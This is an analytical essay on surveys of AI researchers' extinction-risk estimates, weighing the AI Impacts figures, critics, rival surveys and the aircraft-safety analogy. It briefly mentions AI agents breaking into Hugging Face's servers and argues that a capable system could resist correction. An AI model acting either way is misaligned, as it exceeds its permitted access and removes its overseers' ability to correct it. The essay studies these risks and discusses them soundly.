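Weiss-Blatt also objected that some of the 81 were undergraduate or graduate students. Doctoral students do much of the research that machine-learning conferences publish, so it is reasonable to call a student with an accepted paper an AI researcher, which is all that Harris and Raskin or Tegmark claimed. It is harder to justify calling students "top academics," as the *Times* essay did. A senior professor doesn't necessarily know more about the chance of human extinction than a student does, but that phrase would have led readers to give the figure more weight.

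Weiss-Blatt also complains that the survey's questions are vague because they set no time limit and don't explain what "disempowerment of the human species" would involve. This is fair, and it applies to every speaker who quoted the result, since none of them told the audience that the question had no time limit.

The other objection is that AI Impacts had an interest in the outcome. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, handled its finances, and several of its funders worry about AI catastrophe. Tegmark's institute had also supported it. Weiss-Blatt compared the arrangement to an anti-vaccine activist running a study of vaccine safety. Grace replied in the FAQ that money for such surveys is easy to find, so there is little reason to please any one funder, and that much of what AI Impacts raises goes to paying respondents to reduce bias. The researchers'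 interests can't have changed the answers people typed in, though readers may still want to know who paid. AI Impacts also released its data, which is how its critics could count the 81. Any effect of the funders' views would have come through the choice of questions or who agreed to take part.

Weiss-Blatt also thought it "not a coincidence" that no peer-reviewed journal had published the survey. That criticism is now out of date, because a journal published the 2023 survey in 2025, along with counts from 2022. Grace has noted that the *Journal of AI Research* had already published the nearly identical 2016 edition. But that earlier review could not have covered the two extinction questions, which Grace only added in 2022. The figure that Harris and Raskin were quoting in the spring of 2023 had not yet been peer-reviewed.

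Weiss-Blatt called on the *New York Times* and *Time* to print corrections. *Time* last modified the web page of Tegmark's article in August 2026, and it still contained both of his sentences about half of AI researchers.

### "Don't trust one survey"

The technology journalist Kara Swisher challenged Harris on the figure when she interviewed him. According to The Daily Beast, she objected that the claim was based on a single question, with about 150 answers, in a survey that had not been peer reviewed. Harris replied, "Don't trust one survey."

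Harris conceded more than he needed to. Swisher was right about peer review and the number of answers, but Harris could have pointed out that AI Impacts had asked three questions about catastrophe, and that nearly the same share of the 559 people who answered the outcomes question put the chance at 10% or more.

His advice would not have helped his case much in 2023, either. A listener looking for another survey could have found one that Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran among machine-learning researchers in 2019. AI Impacts mentions on its 2022 results page that Zhang's team asked a similar but not identical question about extremely bad outcomes and got a median of 2%. Harris and Raskin did not mention this result to their audiences. In their podcast notes, they put the claim about half of AI researchers at the top of the "Major Takeaways" without indicating that it rested on a single survey.

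The Daily Beast may have the order of events wrong. It reports that Harris gave this answer and "yet, weeks later" co-wrote a *Times* essay centered on the same survey, which would mean he ignored his own warning. But the essay came out on 24 March 2023, and the Center for Humane Technology's *Feed Drop* (2023) shared a Swisher interview on 2 June, saying Harris had "recently" sat down with her. If that is the interview in question, he probably gave the answer after the essay, and it looks more like a retreat under criticism. Swisher may have interviewed him more than once, so the order remains uncertain. The Daily Beast also misdated the talk itself, which is a reason not to rely on its sequence.

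### An accurate version

A speaker who wants to talk about loss of control can say that about half of the 162 respondents who answered that question gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The outcomes question gives a firmer basis for a general statement, because more than three times as many people answered it and AI Impacts published the exact share. Its weakness is the phrase "extremely bad", which the speaker should quote as it stands and not replace with "extinction". The most accurate single sentence would then be:

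In a 2022 survey, 559 researchers who had published at two major machine-learning conferences answered a question about how machines able to outdo people at every task would affect humanity in the long run, if such machines ever exist. Of those researchers, 48% gave at least a 10% chance that the effect would be "extremely bad", such as extinction.

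## Do the respondents speak for AI researchers, and do later surveys agree?

About five in six of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2022 did not reply, so non-response bias could have raised or lowered the "about half" figure.

An invented example shows how large the error could be. Suppose a survey team invites 1,200 researchers, of whom 400 see at least a 10% chance of disaster. A quarter of these 400 reply because the subject interests them, but only one in eight of the other 800 does. With 100 answers from each group, the team reports that half of respondents see at least a 10% chance, although the true share is a third. The overall response rate is 17%, the same as in 2022. The bias could also run the other way. If the worried researchers were busier and replied at half the rate of everyone else, two-thirds of the field would be worried when half of respondents were.

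A low response rate can bias a survey, depending on why people don't respond. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, on the next edition of the survey, describes two people who didn't take part. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face (not the Melanie Mitchell who counted the 81 answers), generally ignores emails from strangers who want more work from her. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Refusals like Dietterich's are more worrying because people who object to questions about extinction would probably have given low answers.

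### The 2023 edition

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023, when ChatGPT was nearly a year old and open letters had put AI risk in the news. It wrote to about 20,000 authors from six publication venues instead of two, and 2,778 of them took part, a response rate of 15%. Grace and colleagues report these results:

| Question | Answers | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes question, "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
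| General question | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| General question, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Control question | 661 | 10% | 51% |

The share behind the plane analogy is still about half. The control question received four times as many answers as in 2022, which reduces the margin of error to about four points either way. The press mostly focused on the other median. According to Scientific American, headlines in early January 2024 reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

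When the question set a 100-year limit, 41% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, compared with 47% when it set no limit. The share would probably have fallen much further if most of the worried respondents had been thinking of the distant future, so most people who see a substantial risk seem to expect it within about a century.

Answers to the outcomes question changed more. The share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38%, and the average probability fell from 14% to 9%. The drop is too big to be due to chance. The new venues don't explain it either, because respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two original conferences, answered much like the full sample.

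Part of the explanation may be that some people quit the 2022 survey before finishing it. Only 559 of its 738 participants (76%) answered the outcomes question, compared with 97% in 2023. If nearly all of the 179 missing people were unworried, the true share in 2022 would also have been about 38%. That is unlikely, so some researchers had probably become less worried. Over the same period, the combined forecast for when machines will outdo people at every task moved 13 years closer, but researchers did not expect worse outcomes.

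### Grace's defence of the sample

Grace made the case for the survey in the AI Impacts FAQ, relying mainly on the 2023 edition. AI Impacts wrote to every author it could reach and described the subject as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk. It sent reminders and paid $50, which should attract some people who care more about the money than about the future of humanity. Recipients could still have guessed more about the subject from the organisers' names or links to earlier surveys. In 2022 Grace tried different logos and affiliations in the invitation and saw no systematic effect on response rates, though she says this was not a careful experiment.

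Few people can have quit the 2023 survey in protest at its questions. About 15% of those who looked at it left without answering anything, and they could see only the first three pages, where extinction is mentioned only on the third. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. This part of the defence is much weaker for the 2022 survey, which Harris and Raskin quoted, because 27% of its participants quit. If all of them would have answered less than 10% to the control question, the true share answering 10% or more would have been about 37% instead of half. But hardly anyone quit the 2023 survey partway, and the share was still 51%, so quitting probably had little effect on the 2022 figure.

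The best evidence comes from a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who chose "very little" or "a little", meaning the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most, gave a median of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as the whole group. People who have barely thought about a danger seem unlikely to take a 15-minute survey to warn the world about it.

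This supports the 5% median, but the plane analogy relies on the share of respondents who said 10% or more. In 2023, 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of such machines, which Grace treats as a rough upper limit on how many could belong to the AI safety community. By a rough calculation, even if all of them gave at least 10% on the control question, removing their answers would only lower the share from 51% to 45%, so they alone can't have produced the result.

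Missing sceptics are harder to correct for, because removing enthusiasts from the sample doesn't add people like Dietterich. In 2024 AI Impacts sent people who declined the survey a link where they could explain why. Only 12 did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences such as campaigns to slow AI down. Grace says this tiny poll might suggest that about 10% of non-respondents stay away because of their opinions, but she doubts the figure is that high. If it were, and if all of them would have answered below 10%, the true share answering 10% or more in 2023 would be about 47%. This estimate also assumes that the other non-respondents resemble the people who answered, which replies from 12 volunteers can't establish.

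AI Impacts also looked up details about people who hadn't replied. Women took part at about 66% of the usual rate, and those who did expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Women were only about a tenth of the people invited, so their underrepresentation can't have changed the results much. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates replied at 84% of the usual rate. Those who replied gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so the group's lower response rate made the field look slightly less worried than it is.

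If the true share of researchers who would give 10% or more in 2023 was only 25%, these worried researchers must have replied about three times as readily as the others, at roughly 31% against 10%. That seems implausible, since the invitation didn't mention risk. A true share of 40% would require a much smaller gap, with about 19% of the worried researchers replying and 12% of the rest, and Grace's evidence doesn't rule that out. This suggests that a large minority of researchers who publish at these venues, and possibly half, would give 10% or more if asked.

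Grace concedes that non-response bias is hard to eliminate. She suggests paying some people much more than $50, to bring in researchers who normally ignore survey requests, and estimating what difference it makes. She also concedes that experts often give inconsistent predictions when the wording changes, and that it isn't clear how much of the probability is for extinction itself.

### Venues and seniority

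Even if everyone invited had answered, the survey would describe only the people on the invitation list. Margaret Mitchell objected that AI Impacts had left out the leading AI ethics conferences, such as FAccT, which covers fairness, accountability and transparency. She is right that this excludes people whose job is to study AI's harms, and nobody knows how they would have answered. Their absence matters less for the plane analogy than for a general claim about AI researchers, because the analogy relies on the views of people who know how the machine works, and the technical conferences are a sensible place to find them.

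Mitchell also suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply, since they get less email, and that the answers might be less wise as a result. But Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the probability people gave to an extremely bad outcome, so having more senior respondents would have left the figures much the same.

Dietterich's main complaint was that AI Impacts told respondents to assume there will be machines that can outdo people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Only the outcomes question made that assumption. A larger share of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% on the extinction questions, which didn't make it, so the assumption can't be what made researchers look worried. At least one respondent also objected to the survey after answering it. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam,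 regretted taking part and complained to Scientific American about speculation on extinction that didn't specify a mechanism.

### A survey that seems to find the opposite

Researchers at University College London (UCL) reached a very different main finding. They first reported their survey in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), and O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) gave a fuller account in *What are AI researchers worried about?* The UCL team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", let people answer in their own words and sorted the 3,718 answers into categories. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Only 3.4% named existential risk.

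| | ESPAI, 2023 | O'Donovan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| When | October 2023 | June and July 2024 |
| People invited | About 20,000 authors from six leading venues | 99,516 authors of AI papers on arXiv, an open online archive |
| Payment | $50 | None |
| Started | 2,778 (15%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished | 2,650 (14%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Answers analysed | 2,778 | 4,260 (4.3%) |
| Question | How probable is extinction or similar disempowerment? | What one thing worries you most? |
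| Main result | 38% to 51% gave 10% or more, depending on wording | 3.4% named existential risk |

O'Donovan and colleagues give the response rate for their UCL survey as 7.6%, while Grace puts it at 4% and compares that with 15% for her own survey, the ESPAI. Both UCL figures are correct. The 7.6% is the number of surveys started divided by the number of invitations, and the 4% matches the completed, consenting responses kept for analysis. The 15% counts everyone who answered any question, so it should be compared with the 7.6%. AI Impacts, which ran the ESPAI, still got about twice the share of invitees to start and nearly three times the share to finish.

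Grace also complained in the AI Impacts FAQ that the UCL team hadn't been transparent about how it chose its population. The 2026 paper largely answers this. O'Donovan and colleagues invited a random sample of researchers whose papers were submitted to four AI-related categories of the archive between January 2020 and February 2024. Their population is broader than Grace's and includes scientists who use AI as a tool in other fields and social scientists who study it. They accept that their respondents are unlikely to represent the field perfectly. A survey from a centre for responsible innovation could attract researchers who care about social harms, just as one from AI Impacts could attract those who worry about extinction.

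But the question's wording explains more of the gap between 3.4% and about half than the sample does. Asking researchers for their greatest worry doesn't measure how likely they think extinction is. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still name misinformation, which is already happening. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers its title question with "Our survey suggests not". A question that allows only one answer can't support that conclusion, because it leaves out everyone's second-greatest worry. It would be safer to say that few researchers put extinction first.

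The 3.4% also depends on which answers count as existential risk. The UCL team had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk gives 12%, which is still a small minority. The share of respondents is probably lower, since one answer could fall into as many as three categories.

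The ESPAI contains a similar result, which got less attention. AI Impacts asked 1,345 of the 2023 respondents how much concern each of 11 possible developments deserved over the next 30 years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked only seventh. Both surveys found much more worry about misinformation and misuse by people than about out-of-control AI. Both also found that most respondents were optimistic. In the ESPAI, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and only 9% of the UCL respondents thought the risks of AI outweigh its benefits.

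Still, anyone who believed in a 10% chance of human extinction, and weighed dangers by both likelihood and severity, ought to find it more worrying than fake videos. People don't always worry in that way, and a harm they can already see may well bother them more than a much larger one decades away. Some ESPAI respondents may also have given 10% because a form asked for a number, and rarely think about the matter otherwise. If that were common, the analogy would be weaker, because we would expect an engineer who believed in a 10% chance of a crash to bring it up without being asked.

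O'Donovan and colleagues make the related criticism that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and they add that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and divided researchers are. The point about privileged knowledge is a serious objection to how people use the figures. The point about hidden disagreement is less convincing, because Grace and colleagues published the whole spread of answers, from people who were sure of a good outcome to people who expected disaster.

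### Newer evidence, and what it measures

AI Impacts ran the ESPAI again in 2024. Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon", but in May 2026 the AI Impacts blog still listed nothing newer than that post. The latest published ESPAI answers on extinction therefore seem to date from October 2023, and AI has changed a lot since then.

Other recent studies don't show how likely AI researchers in general think extinction is. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise three surveys, one of 475 AAAI members, one by the Pew Research Center of 1,013 AI experts, and one by Luye Bao and colleagues of 2,352 AI scientists. They report no probability of extinction from any of these. Bao's survey comes closest, with 41% of the scientists seeing both high risks and high benefits in AI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for patterns in what experts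 on each side believe. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers spoke to 25 leading researchers, who disagreed about whether AI that improves itself is possible and how dangerous it would be. The interviewers chose people for the variety of their views, which is a good way to collect arguments but doesn't show how common each view is.

On 7 November 2026, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in Digital Journal that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. Sandle doesn't name the organisation behind the survey or give the number of people questioned, the response rate or the wording. "Slowing or stopping" could cover anything from a short delay to a permanent ban, and "researchers"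 could mean thousands of conference authors or a few dozen specialists in AI safety. Until those details are known, the figure is weak evidence of what AI researchers think.

Even if the November survey is sound, a majority for slowing down doesn't show that a majority see a 10% chance of extinction. One researcher may want to slow down because of unemployment or cyberattacks, while another may see a 10% risk but want to press on because they expect great benefits or fear that a rival will get there first. The November result is better compared with a question in the 2023 ESPAI, where AI Impacts asked respondents which rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Slower progress was chosen by 35%, the current speed by 27% and faster progress by 39%. If the November respondents were a similar group, opinion has moved towards caution, but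 differences in wording or in who replied could produce the same change. Tech Brew (2025) reported that people in the UCL survey who thought artificial general intelligence inevitable were more likely to favour fast development, so the mix of respondents can affect the result.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) provides firmer evidence about people inside the companies, though it isn't a survey either. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed this statement, which warns of a "real risk" that AI development will outrun our ability to understand or control it. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development, but it doesn't ask for an immediate slowdown or estimate how large the risk is. Only people who agree with a statement sign it, so the signatures can't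 establish what share of their colleagues agree. But the signatories work at the companies that build the most advanced systems, whereas only some of the respondents behind the 10% figure did in 2022.

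## Is a researcher's 10% like an aircraft engineer's 10%?

Aircraft engineers work out a plane's failure probability from its parts, whereas the survey respondents gave a best guess. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, describes the engineers' method in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for makers of large passenger planes. Engineers first list what each system does and what would happen if it stopped working or worked wrongly. They then grade each failure by its effects, from those that inconvenience passengers to "catastrophic" ones, which would cause multiple deaths and usually the loss of the plane.

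Engineers then study each catastrophic failure from two directions. They ask how a component could fail and trace what would follow. They also start from the disaster and draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. They fill in the tree with failure rates from tests and service records. Where necessary, they use simulators, ground tests or flight tests to check that a failure has the effect they expected.

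Suppose an invented plane has two control channels and crashes only if both fail. Each channel fails about once in 100,000 flight hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both in the same hour is

1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 billion

But suppose that one failure in a thousand comes from something that disables both channels at once, such as leaking fluid. The chance of losing both is then about 1/100,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 100 million, a hundred times higher than if the channels failed independently. This is why the FAA wants engineers to search for shared causes, such as a fire, a burst tyre or a design mistake.

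The FAA limits the probability of each catastrophic failure to on the order of one in a billion per flight hour. It also forbids any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, and it counts failures with a shared cause as one failure. The leaking plane would break both rules.

The one-in-a-billion limit began as a fairly rough calculation. In the 1960s, British regulators preparing to certify Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that failures in a plane's systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that such failures should cause less than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Later they assumed that a plane has no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which gives each a limit of one per billion hours. The regulators used judgement at every step, but they started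 from an accident rate for real aircraft.

This method still doesn't produce a probability that the whole plane will crash. Crash rates come from counting crashes, and the FAA says its figures are not accident-rate goals. It considers mistakes by pilots and mechanics infeasible to quantify, and it accepts that engineers can't test every possible state of a complex electronic system. For those systems, manufacturers can instead follow a disciplined process for finding and correcting design errors.

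### How often planes crash

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations' aviation agency, recorded four fatal accidents in 2025, down from ten in 2024 (*Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge*). The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted eight in 38.7 million flights (IATA, 2026). ICAO's rate implies about 36 million departures, a similar amount of flying, so the two counts must differ mainly in which accidents they include.

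The numbers are so small that they vary a lot from year to year. Transportation Today's *Airline accidents drop compared to 2024* reports a steadier five-year figure from Willie Walsh, IATA's director general.

| Source | Period | Fatal accidents | How many times higher 10% is |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | 2025 | 1 in 9 million flights | About 900,000 |
| IATA | 2025 | 1 in 4.8 million flights | About 480,000 |
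| IATA | 2021–2025 | 1 in 5.6 million flights | About 560,000 |

If 10% of today's flights crashed, there would be more than 10,000 crashes a day. At the five-year rate, someone who flew once a day would need about 1,600 years to reach a 10% chance of being in a fatal accident. That rate overstates the risk of the kind of crash Harris and Raskin described, in which everyone aboard dies, because ICAO counts an accident as fatal if at least one person dies.

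No regulator would knowingly certify a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. A passenger who heard that figure from the engineers would assume something was badly wrong with that particular plane.

### "Just made-up numbers"

Noah Giansiracusa objected to the comparison the day after the *New York Times* essay appeared. Giansiracusa (2023) argued in a Twitter thread that flight safety rests on well-understood physics, mechanics and data, while estimates of an AI apocalypse are "completely unscientific, just made-up numbers".

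An airline accident rate and a researcher's 10% are different kinds of number. Eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights is a measured rate, and anyone who doubts it can recount both. The researcher's 10% is a credence, or degree of belief, since there are no earlier attempts at superintelligence to count. Some of the most worried people admit this. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton as calling 10% "not unreasonable" while adding that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace says that readers should treat her respondents' forecasts as "rough estimates".

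We can still have some reason to trust a forecaster's 10% if, of a hundred earlier events they gave a 10% chance, about ten happened. Building such a record requires clearly defined events with deadlines, and Harford points out that waiting for the deadline is not a satisfactory way to test a forecast about everyone dying.

One way around the problem is to forecast smaller disasters too. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, in which AI systems estimate the chance of harms from AI ranging from a thousand deaths to the death of a tenth of humanity. The forecast chance of AI killing roughly a billion people is under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. People will be able to check the forecasts of smaller harms against what happens, but a forecaster who predicts small accidents well may still be wrong about a very different,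 larger one.

The plane analogy can hold without a measured rate, because engineers also estimate probabilities by judgement. Before takeoff, an engineer might find a crack in the wing of a new model and think there is a 10% chance that the wing will break. No accident record covers this crack in this plane, so her 10% is a judgement. The passengers would still be sensible to get off, because she knows how metal behaves under strain and what happens to a plane that loses a wing. The comparison with AI depends on whether researchers have any similar knowledge.

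Sebastian Benthall, who develops software for modelling large groups of people and AI agents, doubts that AI researchers know enough to estimate the risk. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (2026), he argues that most of the relevant facts belong to other fields. If the fear is that AI will help someone design a virus that kills everyone, the risk depends on whether such a virus is possible, which AI researchers haven't established. If the fear is that AI will dominate humanity, the risk depends on how well societies resist domination and how easily people could sabotage the machines' supply of energy and components.

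This is a good objection to any estimate of the whole risk, but it is weaker against the control question, because people who build AI systems should know more than most about whether anyone can control them. Suppose a researcher sees a 40% chance that developers lose control of an advanced system, and a 25% chance that losing control would lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment. Multiplying the two gives 10%. The researcher's expertise helps in estimating the first figure, but much less in estimating the second. If the second should be 2.5%, the total falls to 1%.

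Giansiracusa also thought the experts were biased. Airlines gain nothing by telling customers that flying is risky, he wrote, whereas AI companies benefit from an "aura of omnipotence". That is a reason to be careful with statements by people who sell AI, but it is a less convincing explanation of the survey, because AI Impacts didn't publish anyone's estimate under their name and many respondents had no AI company to promote. Giansiracusa still called the essay's conclusions about what to do "spot on" and strongly agreed that powerful AI systems, like new medicines, need safety checks before release.

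### The Wright brothers and the jumbo jet

Sundin objected in May 2023 that the plane in the analogy didn't exist, even as a blueprint, because nobody knew how to build artificial general intelligence, let alone superintelligence. He compared the survey to asking the Wright brothers in 1903, when they made their first flight, about the risks of flying in a jumbo jet.

This was a fair criticism of the figure Harris and Raskin used. The survey asked about machines that most respondents thought were decades away, and they answered before ChatGPT came out, so their answers can't reflect anything learned since then.

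The comparison fits much less well for a researcher answering in late 2026. AI agents have broken into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face, and AI now solves major research problems in mathematics. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes that Jacob Tsimerman announced, immediately after receiving a Fields Medal, that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety, partly because he didn't see much future for the kind of research he liked. In September, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president about the danger. Ben Green (2026) introduced their letter in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, writing that mathematicians can see for themselves that the speed of development is very worrying.

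An AI researcher today can study systems that already do some of what people fear, and can watch how they behave when they fail. The Wright brothers had no comparable evidence. The systems that survey respondents were asked to imagine, which outperform people at every task, still don't exist, but they are much closer than they were in 2022.

Sundin's remark about the blueprint has held up better, though for a different reason. Developers now know how to make AI more capable, but they train their systems instead of designing them part by part. An aircraft engineer can draw a fault tree because she knows what each component is for. AI developers have no comparable list of parts, so they can't yet calculate the probability of failure in the same way.

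Sundin's comparison also leaves out how flying became safe. If the Wright brothers had guessed that one jumbo jet flight in ten would crash, their guess would have been far too high, partly because they couldn't foresee how much engineers would later learn from accidents. That learning continues. According to Walsh, the rate of fatal accidents fell from one per 3.5 million flights between 2012 and 2016 to one per 5.6 million in the latest five years. AI developers can learn in the same way from limited failures such as the Hugging Face break-in, but nobody would be left to learn from an accident that killed everyone.

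### One in X

Giansiracusa and Sundin both questioned whether researchers know enough to give a 10% estimate. A researcher who answers 10% also may not believe the risk is close to 10%.

Ezra Karger and colleagues found evidence of this in a 2023 experiment that Grace discusses in the FAQ. They showed one group of respondents the odds of some other unlikely events, such as 1 in 300,000 for death by lightning, and then asked for the probability of extinction as "1-in-X". The answers were almost a million times lower than with the usual kind of question. A full millionfold drop would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million. If AI researchers' real beliefs were on this scale, the plane analogy would support boarding, because the risk would be smaller than that of a fatal accident on an ordinary flight.

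The wording could raise or lower people's estimates. A request for a percentage brings to mind whole numbers between 0 and 100, and writing 0.00001 takes deliberate effort. The lightning example pushes estimates down, because anyone who feels that extinction is less likely than a fatal lightning strike has to give an X above 300,000. These respondents had both the examples and the new format, so either could have lowered their answers.

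Grace doubts that the experiment undermines her survey. She argues that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to give a whole number would naturally write 0% or 1%, and it's hard to see how they would get to 5%. And if 5% were a confused way of expressing a tiny probability, the many answers of 10% and 50% would be hard to interpret. She accepts that many of the 0% and 1% answers might mean tiny fractions of a percent, but changing them would not affect the median.

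She also points out that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once. She adds that the lower answers aren't necessarily more reliable. If they were, people who had thought about AI risk for longer should tend to give much lower numbers. In her survey, respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave numbers similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents.

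Her point about whole numbers shows that people probably didn't round a minuscule probability up to 5%. But many of them may have had no number in mind before they saw the question, and such a person could sincerely answer 5% on one form and one in 10 million on another. The evidence from people who had thought about the subject is weaker, because those who find AI frightening are more likely to spend time thinking about it. A better test would be to ask AI researchers in both formats, show them any contradiction and see which answer they keep.

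### Boarding a plane that nobody can assess

Suppose the critics are right that AI researchers have no sound basis for any number. In the analogy, the people who built the plane can't say how likely it is to crash, which is a better reason to stay off than a worrying estimate would be.

The FAA expects a manufacturer to provide convincing evidence that a catastrophic failure won't occur during the entire working life of all planes of that type. A manufacturer would not get a certificate by arguing that nobody could calculate the risk and that critics therefore had no grounds for calling it high. Giansiracusa says that AI lacks the physics and data behind flight safety, which is also why it would not be certified under this standard.

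In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026), the philosopher Richard Chappell makes a similar case without the plane analogy. He argues that we should take precautions if there is even a 1% chance that, within a decade, we will develop technology that we can't be confident humanity would survive. His 1% is the chance that such technology arrives, not the chance that it kills us. To reject the argument on factual grounds, a sceptic needs to be confident either that the technology won't arrive or that we would survive it. The objection that "you can't prove the risk is 10%" doesn't establish either of these.

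An obvious objection is that people could use this reasoning to refuse any new technology. The first train and the first vaccine had no accident record. If everyone had refused to fly until the crash rate was known, there would have been no flights from which to measure it. Every new airliner also makes its first flight without a record of its own.

So not knowing the odds can't be enough reason by itself to stay off a plane. The Wright brothers could reasonably fly without knowing the odds because they were risking their own lives, and other people could learn from a crash. Airliner makers test a new plane with a small crew before they sell tickets, and they can draw on records of similar parts in older planes. Neither approach works for an accident that would kill everyone, including people who never agreed to the test.

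Someone who wants to stop a technology needs a specific reason to think it could cause a catastrophe, because anyone can imagine a new invention destroying the world. For AI, the main reason is that developers can't reliably tell what goals their training has produced, and a capable enough system could resist correction. People can examine that argument without using any percentage.

The survey shows that some people who work in AI are worried about extinction, even if its numbers are poor forecasts. Grace says people have often assumed that nobody in the field is worried, which would be a strong reason for the public to relax if it were true. A speaker can't dismiss the numbers as meaningless when a critic attacks them and then cite them as proof of danger. If the numbers carry no information, the case for staying off the plane depends entirely on the argument about control.

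This reasoning also does not support a permanent refusal. A passenger who stays off because nobody has assessed the plane should be willing to board once somebody has assessed it and found it safe.

### How much weight the number can bear

The argument over these numbers became much louder in September 2026, when millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of extinction, as Axios reported. Amanda Shendruk, who writes the data newsletter Not-Ship, responded that readers should ignore the figures. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and contrasts it with the odds of dying in a plane crash, which are based on more than a century of safety data.

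Shendruk doesn't think combining many experts' answers helps. She cites a 2022 exercise in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts in AI and forecasting about threats to humanity. In nearly every group, individual estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ran from 0% to about 75%. The highest group median was 4.75%, but she thinks taking a median only turns many baseless numbers into one.

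Whether she is right depends on what the individuals know. If a hundred people look at a jar of sweets and guess how many it holds, their average can be very accurate because the high and low guesses offset each other. If none of them has seen the jar, their average reflects only what they imagine jars to be like. AI researchers are somewhere in between, since they have seen the early systems but not the one in question.

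One result from the 2023 survey supports Shendruk. Respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines had the same median estimate as everyone else, which suggests that studying the subject doesn't change people's estimates much. If the estimates came from expert knowledge, we would expect study to change them, just as examining a cracked wing would change an aircraft engineer's answer.

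Gowers is as uncertain as Shendruk about the size of the risk but draws a different conclusion. He says he is far too unsure to persuade anyone of a particular position, and until recently he worried more about climate change. But he agreed to advise Tsimerman's new Mathematical AI Safety Institute because he didn't know how worried he ought to be and the stakes were so high. If mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he writes, they would save over eight million lives in expectation, one-thousandth of the world's population.

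This calculation works equally well whether the original risk is 2% or 20%, so Gowers doesn't need to settle that dispute, but the risk must be at least 0.1%. If it were one in 20 million, as the 1-in-X answers might suggest, removing it completely would save only about 400 lives in expectation. The 0.1% reduction is also a guess, as nobody could measure whether an institute had achieved it. A decision like his depends on whether the risk is nearer to one in a hundred or one in ten million. The survey is some evidence for the higher figure, though the Karger experiment makes it weaker than it first appears.

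The software engineer Jake Gold argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) that most people who hear "10%" from someone at an AI company take it for an expert estimate based on evidence. He wants researchers to leave out the percentage and explain how things could go wrong. That would prevent this misunderstanding, but "a serious risk" might mean one in five to the speaker and one in a million to the listener. Tetlock began asking forecasters for numbers because their verbal predictions were too vague to check. A researcher could instead give a range and say that it is a guess.

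Even a perfectly accurate figure would be of limited use. Harford retells scenario planner Kees van der Heijden's story about a mainframe maker whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. They never seriously asked what form the computers would take, so they didn't consider that the demand might be for laptops and games consoles. Similarly, developers who knew that the risk from AI was exactly 10% would still not know what to fix, whereas engineers can see from a fault tree which part of the plane to strengthen.

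## What changes when the picture is Russian roulette?

In Russian roulette, a player loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at their own head and pulls the trigger. The chance of death can be calculated without surveying experts. It is one in six, or 16.7%, which is higher than the 10% in the plane analogy.

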